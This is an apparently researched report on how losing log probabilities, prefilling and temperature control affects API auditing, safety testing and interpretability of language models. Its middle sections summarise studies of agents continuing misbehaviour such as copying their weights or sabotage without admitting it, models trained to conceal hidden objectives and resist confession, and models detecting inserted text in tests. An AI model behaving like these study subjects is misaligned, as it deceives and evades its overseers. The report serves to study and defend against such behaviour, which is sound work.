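In laboratory tests on nine open-weight models, Border Inputs reached an AUC of 0.9, close to the accuracy of log probability tracking, at a cost of $2.20 a year. The best competing text-only method, Model Equality Testing at temperature zero, reached 0.61 at the same price and 0.88 at $67 a year.

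The team then searched for Border Inputs on 131 live endpoints. It found at least one on 73% of them using 1,000 prompts, and on 78% using more prompts and a workaround for reasoning models. That is more than three times the share of endpoints that returned log probabilities in the earlier study, but the two samples differ. The newer sample left out free endpoints and those with an average price above $0.50 per million tokens, which excludes most leading closed models.

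An earlier search of 93 endpoints included some closed models. It found Border Inputs on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 through Anthropic's own API, but none on Gemini 3 Flash after about 15,000 requests. The team monitored 53 of these endpoints for 23 days and detected lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these changes, in which the company redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion.

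#### Fixed temperatures and hidden reasoning

All these results depended on setting the temperature, which Anthropic has not allowed since Claude Opus 4.7. The team reports no tests on endpoints that refuse the setting, but the formula can be used to estimate the effect. At a fixed temperature of 1, prompts with two likely answers would be easy to find, but detecting a small shift between those answers would take about 157,000 replies in the example above, so Border Inputs would have little advantage over ordinary counting.

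Reasoning models pose a separate problem because the first token they write belongs to their reasoning. Chauvin and colleagues first tried to switch the reasoning off. If that failed, they allowed a limited amount of reasoning and used its first word. With this workaround, they found Border Inputs on only three more endpoints, and each request cost more because of the extra tokens. They could not use the method at all on two endpoints that served OpenAI's gpt-oss models through Amazon's cloud, because the API hid the reasoning.

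Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 have both problems, because their reasoning is always on and hidden by default. A tester could use the first word of the visible answer instead, but that word depends on hidden reasoning that varies between requests. The published method therefore seems unworkable on these models.

It is more likely to work on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra, which allow a custom temperature when reasoning is off. If OpenAI uses the same weights with reasoning on, a change to those weights should also show up with reasoning off. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

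### Catching resellers without either feature

Larger substitutions are easier to catch. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests for them using facts near the limit of a model's knowledge. The tester asks the official API for obscure numbers and keeps the questions that get the same answer every time, even if that answer is wrong. A different model is unlikely to make all the same mistakes. The tester then measures how often the official API's later answers differ from its original ones, and checks whether the reseller's answers differ significantly more often.

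Suppose the official API gives inconsistent answers to at most 10% of the questions. If a reseller's answers differ from the official ones on 18 out of 100 questions, the test flags it, because an honest reseller would differ on 18 or more only about 1% of the time.

In trials with 16 commercial models, the method detected all 155 substitutions that could have saved a reseller money or trouble, and wrongly flagged none of the 16 endpoints that served the model they advertised. When Fang and colleagues tested 28 endpoints on six reseller platforms, seven failed the check. Checking GPT-6 Astra, which returns no log probabilities and has a fixed temperature, costs about $0.67 once the tester has prepared the questions.

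This test is a good defence against resellers, but it doesn't replace log probability tracking. The team chose questions whose answers stay the same when the system prompt, temperature or server changes, so the test misses many small differences by design. It also uses the official API as the standard for comparison. A researcher who repeated the questions on the official API months later would probably notice if the model had been completely replaced, but could easily miss a slight retraining.

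### Providers that try to avoid detection

A provider that wants to hide a substitution can make it harder to find. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested how well several checks hold up against this:

- **Text classifiers.** Earlier work had trained classifiers to tell different models' writing apart with about 98% accuracy. On original and quantized versions of the same model, their accuracy was around 50%, no better than guessing.
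- **Asking the model what it is.** Replies usually named the model's family or developer but not its size or precision. A hidden instruction to claim another identity usually worked.
- **Benchmarks.** Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test, and its quantized version scored 77.8%. A provider that hides the temperature can also blame a lower score on that setting.
- **Model Equality Testing.** When only 20% of the replies came from a quantized model, the test raised an alarm about 5% of the time, no more often than it would for an honest provider. On smaller models, it detected quantization less than 20% of the time even when every reply came from the quantized version.

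The last result is much worse than the 77.4% that Gao and colleagues reported, though their figure was a median that also covered watermarks and heavier compression. Legitimate differences between servers also make checking harder. At temperature zero, Cai and colleagues never got exactly the same text from a commercial API as from their own copy of the model.

Newer methods are better at detecting occasional substitution. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for open-weight models in which the tester scores each reply with their own copy of the advertised model. The test adjusts for an unknown temperature, then counts the replies that are still far too improbable under that model. When a provider swapped 10% of its replies, the test detected this with 200 requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 trial settings. Model Equality Testing detected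 none of these cases in the paper's comparison. But in one realistic setting, *API-TAIL* missed every case in which the substitute was an earlier release of the same model. It also can't check closed models, because the tester needs the weights.

Cai and colleagues consider log probabilities the strongest software check, provided the tester has a trusted copy of the model for comparison. A provider can still withhold log probabilities, or try to recognise the test's requests and send them to the genuine model while sending everything else to a cheaper one. Any test with predictable prompts is open to this second tactic, including one that always sends the letter "x". Testers can vary their prompts to avoid recognition, and the log probability tracking study found that almost any short prompt works.

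Specialised hardware could provide much stronger evidence. Some processors can run a model in a sealed environment and produce a cryptographic record of the software and weights they loaded. In a test by Cai and colleagues with 64 simultaneous requests, this reduced tokens generated per second by less than 3%. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a lighter alternative for APIs that show summaries of a model's reasoning. The model's word choices in the summary carry a secret statistical pattern that an auditor can check with a key. This can show which model wrote the summary, but a different model could still have written the answer. Both approaches need the provider's cooperation, which auditors can't count on unless they have a legal right to it.

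## What do safety testing and interpretability lose without prefilling and sampling controls?

Safety testers use prefilling to study what a model does after something has gone wrong. They write the beginning of a bad action or a confession and let the model continue it. The newest Claude models reject prefilling but still accept invented earlier replies, so testers can still run some of these tests, but not those that intervene partway through a reply or a line of reasoning. Fixed sampling settings limit testing less. They mainly make it more expensive to detect small differences between two versions of a prompt.

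### Starting from a rare state

Suppose that a model working as an agent, using tools such as email or a command line, begins to sabotage its user's project in 1 of every 10,000 runs. A tester would need about a million runs to see what it does next in 100 such cases. With prefilling, the tester can write the first act of sabotage into the model's response and needs only 100 runs. These runs let the tester estimate how likely the model is to continue, but not how often sabotage begins. That likelihood matters because a model that nearly always stops after one bad step is much less dangerous than one that carries on and hides what it did.

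Testers can present their own text as the model's at the start of its current reply, in complete earlier replies, or in its reasoning. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) call all of these prefills in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. To find models for their experiments, they sent unfinished replies such as "I prefer coffee because I" to 75 combinations of model and provider. Only 23 combinations continued the sentence in all three trials.

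A blocked prefill doesn't always cause an error. According to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), the company's agent-building software now adds a user message after the unfinished reply when a Claude model doesn't support prefilling. This avoids the error, but the model starts a new reply instead of continuing the unfinished one. That suits most developers, but a researcher might not notice that it has changed their experiment.

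### Will a model continue its own misbehaviour?

Wang and colleagues built a test from 500 artificial transcripts in which an AI agent does something seriously wrong, such as copying its weights to an outside server, sabotaging research or opening data without permission. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the transcripts, and a second model checked each draft until it looked realistic. In each transcript, the researchers picked a random message from the last quarter of the messages showing misbehaviour, cut the transcript just before it, and gave the earlier part to the model under test as if it were the model's own history. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the model's single continuation carried on the misbehaviour and whether it admitted that the earlier actions were wrong.

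GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the misbehaviour about 94% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 about 92%, compared with 76% for the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. Models admitted what "they" had done far less often. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate, at about 48%, and most models were below 10%. When a model returns to its task without admitting the misbehaviour, the user doesn't learn that anything went wrong. Testers would struggle to discover this with ordinary prompts, because they would first have to wait for the model to misbehave.

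This test uses complete earlier messages, so it ran on GPT-5.2 and should also run on current Claude models, as long as the invented history contains no encrypted reasoning blocks. The same is true when testers replay one agent's record to another model to see what it does next. But without prefilling, testers can't start the model in the middle of a message, such as halfway through a command that deletes a log.

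### Hidden objectives and withheld knowledge

Prefilling can also bring out information that a model has learned but doesn't disclose. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then tested ways to uncover it. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) built on this with three kinds of secret-keeping model. The first gave hints about a word it would never say. The second followed coded instructions without revealing them. The third denied knowing the user's gender but tailored its advice to it.

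A researcher could simply ask for the secret and start the model's reply with "My secret is:". A smaller model then read the reply and guessed the secret. It succeeded more than 90% of the time on the coded instructions, with five guesses each, and on the user's gender, where a blind guess would be right half the time. Prefilling did much worse on the secret word because training had strongly suppressed that English word, though asking for it in another language helped. Methods that read the model's internal states also helped, but less than prefilling. An outsider with an API that accepts prefills could therefore do better on these tasks than someone with white-box access who didn't use prefills.

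The advantage is smaller when the model has learned to resist. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or favouring a particular country. They also trained the models not to confess under attacks that included prefills. An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The table shows how often one of the guesses was right.

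| Tool added to ordinary chat | Agent writes the inputs itself | A helper model writes many varied inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | Not tested |
| Prefilling the reply | About 35% | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's next message | About 35% | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with no chat format | About 35% | 58.0% |

Prefilling helped only when a helper model wrote many varied prefills. Some of that gain may have come from the helper rather than the prefilling, since no set-up had a helper write ordinary chat messages in the same way. The gains also came mostly in models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. They were modest for models trained on example conversations, and largely disappeared when those models had also received the stronger training against confessing.

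The two best tools in the table, having the model write the user's next message and having it continue plain text, need more than prefilling. The auditor also has to control the markers that separate the turns of a conversation, which ordinary chat APIs don't allow. Restoring prefilling would therefore give auditors of closed models only part of what they can do with open-weight ones.

#### Secrets that nobody planted for a test

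Models that researchers have trained to keep secrets may be easier to expose than models that learned to do so in ordinary development. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* by studying Chinese open-weight models, whose developers train them to censor politically sensitive topics. They asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions and compared the answers with more than 1,500 facts. The answers were often false but occasionally true, so the models evidently had some of the knowledge.

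Prefilling the reply with a rephrased version of the question reduced refusals and got the model to state more true facts. Changing the persona worked even better. The researchers dropped the chat format and had the model continue a document in which a censored AI gives an evasive answer, an analyst criticises it, and a speaker called "Unbiased AI" begins to reply. The model then often wrote as that speaker. Some of what it wrote was still false, but often only because it was describing what a censored model would say.

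Casademunt and colleagues also made the models more truthful by first putting 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions into the conversation. This method needs neither prefilling nor control of the chat format, so researchers can use it with a closed model too. But no method removed all the falsehoods, so auditors do better with several methods than with one.

Reasoning was another obstacle. The smaller Qwen3 model kept reasoning even when the researchers closed its reasoning section immediately, so prefilling its answer was particularly ineffective. Allowing prefills again on a model that always reasons, such as Claude Opus 5.5, might therefore help auditors less than it would have with older models.

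(Researchers who alter a model's persona by changing its activations also use prefills in their experiments, as Wang and colleagues note. Those experiments need white-box access anyway, so outsiders who study closed models can't run them with or without prefilling.)

### Do models notice the inserted text?

All these methods work best if the model treats the inserted text as its own. Wang and colleagues call a model's ability to tell inserted text from its own "prefill awareness". They measured it with harmless choices, such as between indie and blockbuster games, so that a model wouldn't object just because the text was dangerous. They kept the questions that a model answered the same way in seven wordings, inserted text arguing for the other option, and let the model continue. They then asked it whether someone else had written any of its earlier text.

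Claude Opus 4.5 noticed some of the insertions and never raised a false alarm:

| Where the researchers inserted text | Noticed by Opus 4.5 | Noticed after the text imitated its usual answers |
|---|---|---|
| In reasoning (a visible stand-in) | 34% | 6% |
| At the start of the reply | 35% | 0% |
| As a complete earlier reply | 9% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected insertions more often: 89% of those in reasoning and 66% of those at the start of a reply. Four of the eight models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3) almost never detected them. Opus 4.5 detected insertions least often when they were complete earlier replies, the kind that closed APIs still allow.

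The figure for reasoning is less informative than it looks because the researchers couldn't write into a closed model's hidden reasoning. Instead, they put the inserted text in a visible section of the reply marked as thinking. When Opus 4.5 explained why it suspected these insertions, 97% of its explanations cited odd structure, almost always the visible marker, which an insertion in its real reasoning wouldn't have.

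Detection also depended on how the researchers asked. Opus 4.5 noticed up to 95% of the insertions in reasoning when they let it reason before answering the question about authorship. Warning it in advance raised detection by 24 to 28 percentage points. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) also warns the model, telling Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that there is a 50% chance that researchers wrote the start of its reply. A model made suspicious in this way may detect much more than it would in normal use.

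Models can also resist inserted text without reporting it. Opus 4.5 returned to its own preference in 49% of the reasoning cases, and in about half of those it did not say that the text was foreign. A researcher who counted only explicit reports would underestimate how often prefills fail to steer the model.

#### What this means for the test results

After the misalignment test, Wang and colleagues asked the models whether they had written the earlier messages. Opus 4.5 correctly denied it for 88% of the transcripts. Suppose a model recognises 88% of the transcripts as fake and always behaves well in those, but continues the misbehaviour in half of the rest. It would score 94% on the test, although it might continue its own misbehaviour half the time.

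But this is a worst case, and the 88% figure has no control because the researchers had no examples of Opus 4.5 itself behaving so badly. They couldn't check whether it would disown those too. Another of their experiments suggests that models may be reacting to the content. On questions about ethics and seeking power, Opus 4.5 rejected text inserted in its reasoning 87% of the time, but its ability to identify the text as foreign fell almost to chance. It usually blamed the question or described the text as its own mistake.

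Results on harmless transcripts were also inconsistent. With one wording of the question, Opus 4.5 distinguished its own programming work from other models' with 80% accuracy, but its accuracy on ordinary chats was 52%, where guessing would score 50%. GPT-5.2 scored 41% on programming work and 74% on chats. Some models were more likely to claim work as their own if it had succeeded. In one set of transcripts, the testing software had added hidden tags to GPT-5.2's messages, and Opus 4.5 cited the tags as evidence. Removing them changed its answers on chat logs by 24 percentage points.

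When Wang and colleagues asked 14 models to continue altered conversations, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever mentioned the alteration without being asked, and they rarely did. *Prefill awareness*, an earlier post by Africa, Souly and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, also describes the ability to notice alterations as shallow and rarely spontaneous. Models may still have noticed alterations they didn't mention.

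Losing prefilling on new Claude models therefore matters less than it would if the method gave trustworthy results on every model. A good score on a prefill test was already weak evidence that a recent Claude model was safe, though a bad score is still a useful warning. Testers who still have the feature can improve their tests by writing prefills in the model's own style, since the odds that Opus 4.5 would notice a prefill rose almost fivefold when another model had rephrased the text. On models that don't accept prefills, testers can still measure awareness by replacing complete earlier replies, as Wang and colleagues did with Opus 4.6.

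### Changing the input and watching the scores

Interpretability researchers usually look inside a model to find out why it gives a particular answer. If they can't, they can change one part of the input and measure how much the probability of a fixed answer changes. Scoring a supplied text is important here because a piece of information can influence a model without changing the answer it gives.

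*Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to email a contract to Alice. Its prompt contains her address from a trusted directory, but also outdated information and an untrusted note naming someone else. The agent may choose the right address and still have given the note some weight. If the directory entry were missing, the agent might send the contract to the person named in the note.

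To measure this influence, the audit adds up the log-odds of the tokens in the correct answer:

$$v = \sum_{t=1}^{m} \log\frac{q_t}{1-q_t}$$

where $q_t$ is the probability of the answer's token $t$, given the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens. Suppose the answer is one token long and the note lowers its probability from 95% to 87%. The score falls from 2.94 to 1.90. The agent would still nearly always pick the right address, so someone watching its actions would see little sign of the note's influence.

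Liao and colleagues ran the audit on 450 tasks. Across four open-weight models, adding a claim that pointed to a wrong answer lowered the correct answer's score by an average of 2.08 when the claim's source was labelled as trusted, and by 1.10 when it was labelled as untrusted. The untrusted label weakened the claim's effect but didn't eliminate it. Switching the label changed the chosen action in only 5.4% of cases.

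In a task about airline baggage, the user had authorised two bags, but an old preference listed four. Qwen3-4B correctly chose two. When the researchers removed the user's authorisation, the model chose four, and when they also removed the old preference, it went back to two. To find such combinations systematically, they scored every subset of the eight pieces of information in each task, which took about 1.4 million scores. Replacing each score with 100 sampled replies would take about 140 million replies, and the estimates would still miss small shifts.

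#### The weaker test for closed models

Closed APIs don't score supplied text, so as a proxy Liao and colleagues asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini whether the information supported a proposed answer, and compared the log probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first token. They then removed the unauthorised information and measured how much the difference changed. The other closed models they tried returned no usable log probabilities.

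They expected larger shifts on tasks where unauthorised information had a large effect on the open-weight results. With the two most reliable wordings, the average shift for GPT-4o mini was 3.69 on those tasks and 2.98 on the others. For GPT-4o the shifts were 1.41 and 1.45, so the proxy didn't separate the two groups. GPT-4o may be sensitive to different tasks from the open-weight models, or the proxy may be too crude. Finding out which would require scoring the answers directly.

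The proxy has some value, since a yes-or-no version of the audit gave results that correlated with direct scoring at about 0.75 on two open-weight models. But judging whether an answer is supported is a different task from choosing it, and Hu and Levy identified the same problem in questions about grammar.

Researchers can measure large effects without log probabilities. In *Reading Too Much into Context*, Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested whether accounts of other people's successes and failures influenced models' choices in 24 everyday decisions, each between a more cautious and a less cautious option. They counted the choices in ten replies to each prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the less cautious option about 50% of the time with no extra text and almost never after reading about failures. Claude Opus 4.7 chose it 41% of the time with no extra text, under 1% after accounts of failures and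 83% after accounts of successes.

Each of these percentages comes from 2,880 replies, so random variation in the replies adds less than one percentage point of error. The reported confidence intervals extend 15 points or more on either side, mostly because there were only 24 decisions. More decisions would have narrowed the intervals far more than log probabilities would. Zheng and colleagues used answer probabilities in their experiments on product choices, online opinions and false claims, but ran those experiments only on open-weight models.

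### Cutting the reasoning and trying again

A reasoning model's written steps don't necessarily explain its answer. One way to find out which steps matter is to cut the reasoning after a particular sentence, have the model continue from there many times, and count the answers. If $r_1,\dots,r_i$ are the first $i$ sentences and $a$ is an answer, the effect of sentence $i$ is

$$\Delta_i = P(a \mid r_1,\dots,r_i) - P(a \mid r_1,\dots,r_{i-1})$$

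Suppose an agent has made a mistake and is deciding whether to report it. Researchers sample 100 continuations from the end of its fourth sentence, and 30 lead to a report. Its fifth sentence is "The user would want to know", and 85 of 100 continuations from there lead to a report. That sentence raised the chance of a report by 55 percentage points (standard error about 6) compared with what the agent would usually have written next. If the chance had been 95% at every point sampled, the agent would probably have reported the mistake whatever it wrote in those sentences.

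Researchers can also edit a sentence in a model's reasoning before letting the model continue. If they delete a thought about being caught and the model still reports its mistake, that thought probably wasn't the reason.

These experiments require researchers to read the reasoning, stop it at a chosen point and make the model continue from there. Researchers can't do any of this on a closed model with encrypted reasoning. A user can send back all of Claude's reasoning or none of it, but not part of it. Researchers can still repeat the whole request and count how often each answer appears, but this shows only that the answer varies, not which reasoning step caused the difference.

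With reasoning switched off, a model can still write its steps in the visible reply, and prefilling would let researchers cut those steps short and have the model continue from there. Claude Haiku 4.5 still allows this. But visible steps may differ from what the model would have written in hidden reasoning, and Opus 4.5's reaction to the visible thinking marker shows how easily this substitute can disturb an experiment. On models that reject prefills, researchers would have to paste the unfinished steps into a user message and ask the model to continue them, which changes the task again.

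### Replication and variety

At temperature zero, the same request should give the same reply. Some APIs also accept a seed, a number that fixes the random draws so that researchers can repeat a reply at a higher temperature. Neither setting controls the small numerical noise in the logits. If noise changes one token in a thousand, a 500-token reply has about a 39% chance of at least one changed token, and everything after that token may be different. Neither setting can reproduce a result once the provider has changed or retired the model.

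Temperature zero is more useful for comparing two prompts. Liao and colleagues always took the model's most likely action, so when two replies differed, the cause was nearly always the difference between the prompts. At temperature 1, a model that chooses one action 90% of the time and another 10% of the time gives different answers to two identical prompts in 18% of cases, which would obscure the 5.4% they were trying to measure. Researchers who can't lower the temperature have to send each prompt repeatedly and compare how often the model chooses each action. Even 20 replies per prompt would have raised Liao and colleagues' total from 6,750 replies to 135,000 for each model.

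Wang and colleagues report using GPT-5 as a judge at temperature zero, but OpenAI fixes that model's temperature, so the service they used may have ignored the setting. This probably made little difference, because a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed closely with GPT-5.

Studies that measure the variety of a model's answers lose more. Suppose two models answer a question with a single token at temperature 1. Model A gives three answers with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. Model B gives one answer 90% of the time and ten others 1% of the time each. Two replies from A differ 18% of the time and two from B differ 19%, so the models look almost equally repetitive. At temperature 2, the figures are 45% and 74%, which shows that B has many more alternatives.

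If the temperature is fixed at 1, researchers can still find model B's rarer answers by collecting several hundred replies. But on Claude models that fix top-p at 0.99, they would never see model A's third answer, however many replies they collected, because the first two account for 99% of the probability.

The default settings are good enough for other purposes. Someone who wants to know how repetitive a model seems to its customers should test it with the settings that customers get. Casademunt and colleagues pooled ten replies at temperature 1 to see which facts a censored model would reveal. Higher temperatures may add little to such work. Cywiński and colleagues found them largely ineffective at getting models to reveal secrets, and much of the small benefit came from stray clues in less coherent text.

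## Can open-weight models stand in for closed ones?

Researchers who lose log probabilities or prefilling on a closed model can still use both on an open-weight one. That is often good enough for developing a method or explaining how language models work in general. But researchers can't use an open-weight model to find out how well calibrated a particular closed model, such as Claude Opus 5.5, is or whether its safeguards hold. The best open-weight model is also about three months behind the best closed models in general ability, and in October 2026 the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months. Attackers can switch to open-weight models more easily than researchers can, because they rarely care which model they use.

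### General methods and mechanisms

In an article republished by the technology publisher O'Reilly, even a critic of the restrictions says log probabilities, prefilling and full reasoning are easily available with open weights. The critic warns that closed providers could lose developers as a result. This availability suggests that researchers lose little when a closed API drops a feature.

For some research, an open model is the better subject. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) sets out what access different questions require. To show that a language model can do something at all, researchers need one example, from any model. To explain a behaviour by looking inside the model, they need the weights, and sometimes the training data or code as well. To measure how a model behaves, they need to know that it won't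 change between experiments and that nothing outside the model is shaping its replies. A closed product may add hidden instructions and filters, and its provider can retire it. Researchers who keep a copy of an open-weight model and run it themselves avoid these problems.

Katz used rating curves to test whether surprisal could place a text on a scale, and small Qwen models were enough to show that it could. According to Katz, a widely used evaluation program already scores answers by their log probabilities on hundreds of benchmarks, so an open model fits into existing research with little extra work.

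The best example of a general mechanism found in open-weight models is that safety training acts mainly on the first few words of a reply. Experiments on Llama 2 and Gemma showed this, and it helps explain why prefilling also worked on closed models. But those experiments couldn't show how far into a reply safety training reached in any version of Claude.

### Claims about a particular product

Calibration varies too much between models for one to stand in for another. In Hsiao's tests of language models as judges, eight closed models given the same improved prompt had calibration errors ranging from 3.3% to 13.5%, so testing an open-weight model would not have revealed the error of any of them.

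Researchers also can't use an open model to detect changes to a closed one. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of whether models could recognise prime numbers, in which the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by as much as 60% when OpenAI replaced the March 2023 versions with the June ones. A downloaded model would have scored the same in both months, so testing it would not have revealed the change in GPT-4.

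Open-weight and closed models differ most in their safeguards. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports a median safety violation rate of 23.7% for 26 closed models and 72.8% for 46 open-weight ones. Using only the open-weight models to estimate the median rate for closed ones would have given a figure about three times too high. There are exceptions, such as an old version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model with a violation rate of 93.3%.

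An open-weight model can be a poor stand-in even for a closed model from the same developer. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a test of AI agents, direct attacks on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b succeeded 70% of the time, and the model was much less safe overall than OpenAI's closed GPT-5.2. The two models also differ in age and ability, so their safety training may not account for the whole difference.

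Some of a closed product's protection may come from outside the model. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports results on GPT-4o mini that suggest OpenAI was applying extra moderation behind the scenes. Such moderation is good for users but makes it hard to tell how fine-tuning changed the model itself. With an open-weight model, researchers could isolate the effect of fine-tuning, but they still wouldn't know how OpenAI's product behaves with its moderation in place.

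### Measuring whether findings carry over

Researchers usually assume that results from open models apply to closed ones. A team at Meta tested the assumption. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families on 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages. They first measured how strongly each model leaned towards "yes":

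$$\ell(x) = \log P(\text{yes} \mid x) - \log P(\text{no} \mid x)$$

They then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded the change:

$$\Delta\ell_i = \ell(x) - \ell(x \text{ without sentence } i)$$

Suppose an open model gives "yes" a probability of 90% and "no" 10%, and deleting a sentence from the prompt changes this to 60% and 40%. The log-odds of "yes" fall from 2.20 to 0.41, so the sentence had an effect of 1.79. Suppose the same deletion moves a closed model only from 88% and 12% to 86% and 14%, an effect of 0.18. Both models still favor "yes", but the sentence had a much larger effect on the open model.

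The team measured agreement between two models with $r^2$, the share of the variation in one model's results that a straight-line prediction from the other's explains. Across pairs of one open and one closed model, the median was 0.67 for the leanings and 0.40 for the effects of deleting a sentence. At an $r^2$ of 0.40, the typical error of a prediction based on the open model is 77% as large as the error from always guessing the closed model's average effect. Some pairs agreed much less, with values as low as 0.10 for the leanings and 0.03 for the effects.

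Even the 0.67 overstates the agreement, because two models that both answer most questions correctly will agree for that reason alone. For Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, $r^2$ fell from 0.66 over all the questions to 0.42 and 0.35 when the team separated them by correct answer. On questions that both models answered correctly, they agreed more about the effects of sentences than about how strongly to lean towards an answer. The contrast between the two medians is therefore partly an artefact of shared correct answers, but the figure for the effects is still low.

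An open model's attention, the weight it gives to each earlier token as it processes a text, typically explained less than 1% of the variation in how closed models responded to deletions. Attention patterns were very similar across different open models (median $r^2$ of about 0.9), so researchers could find the same pattern in every open model they examined and still be wrong about what drives GPT-4o's answers.

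Chlenski and colleagues left out Claude and GPT-5 because they had no log probabilities for those models. When a provider removes access to log probabilities, researchers therefore also lose the easiest way to measure how well an open model can stand in for a closed one. The study covers only classification tasks, and its closed models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, so nobody knows whether the figures would be better or worse for the leading models of December 2026.

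*Position* (2025) is more optimistic. It argues that safety findings carry over reliably from small models to large ones, and proposes requiring leading developers to release small "analog" versions of their closed models. Its evidence includes steering vectors, which are changes to a model's activations that push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Vectors from models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters worked on much larger ones, usually within 5 to 10% of the success of vectors made for the larger model. But applying a vector requires access to the larger model's activations, so outsiders couldn't have run this test through an ordinary closed API. A small model built with the developer's own data and training methods might well be a better substitute than an unrelated one, but only the developer could check this.

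Jailbreaks also transfer unevenly from open models to closed ones. *JailBound* (2026) found that attacks developed on an open Qwen model were least successful on closed systems from Anthropic and OpenAI.

### The capability gap

Some behaviour appears only in the strongest models, so it matters how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes each open model's score on a general index and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached it. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry for the research group Epoch AI, makes a similar comparison for cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports the UK AI Security Institute's own tests.

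| Measure | Leading open-weight model | Time behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General index, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| General index, American models only | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| UK institute's cyber tests, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |

Kimi was only 64 days behind when the Chinese company Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, but the gap grows by one day each day until a better open model appears. Epoch AI's comparison came before that release, so the cybersecurity gap may have changed since. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, also caution that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

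The measured gap also depends on the benchmark. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis, found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on those with private questions. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which may make open models look closer than they are. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

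Even three months is a long time in this research. If a worrying behaviour had first appeared in Claude Fable 5.1, researchers would have waited 64 days for open weights at that level. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in the same month that those weights arrived, and a careful study would have taken months more.

Models with equal scores can also behave differently. In the experiments on prefill awareness, three open-weight models almost never noticed inserted text, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did. A team with access only to the open models could easily have concluded that prefill tests aren't affected by models noticing the insertion. If a behaviour comes from one company's training rather than from general ability, it might never appear in an open model.

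### The cost of running the largest models

The open models closest to the frontier are also the hardest to run. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). At 16 bits each, the parameters take up 6 terabytes, so just holding them in memory requires at least 32 chips with 192 gigabytes each. Compressing the parameters to 4 bits reduces this to eight chips, but it may also change the model's behaviour. In the FAR.AI study of prefilling, Struppek and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking only in 4-bit form.

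Renting is much cheaper. Moonshot's own API charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, as Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The audit of how agents use information, which needed about 1.4 million scores, would cost roughly $2,800 at the input price, assuming 1,000 tokens per prompt. But the researcher would need a host that scores supplied text, and many hosts don't return log probabilities at all. An ordinary API also doesn't expose the model's internals. Chlenski and colleagues used hosted versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama models because they lacked the computing power to run them, and they appear to have examined the internals only of models with 14 billion parameters or fewer.

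A smaller model avoids the expense but lags further behind the frontier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year or less. That lag is fine for work on general mechanisms but much too long for studying a behaviour that has just appeared in the strongest models.

### What attackers can do without closed models

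If a closed model such as Claude refuses to write working attack code, the user can try an open-weight model, which has weak safeguards that the user can remove. Withdrawing a feature from a closed API therefore protects only against misuse that the closed model can help with and open ones can't.

Suppose an attacker's chance of carrying out some harmful project is $C$ with the closed model's help and $O$ with an open model's. The chance of jailbreaking the closed model is $j_1$ if the API offers the feature and $j_0$ if it doesn't, and an attacker who fails falls back on the open model. As long as $C$ is greater than $O$, removing the feature lowers the attacker's overall chance of success by

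$$(j_1 - j_0)(C - O)$$

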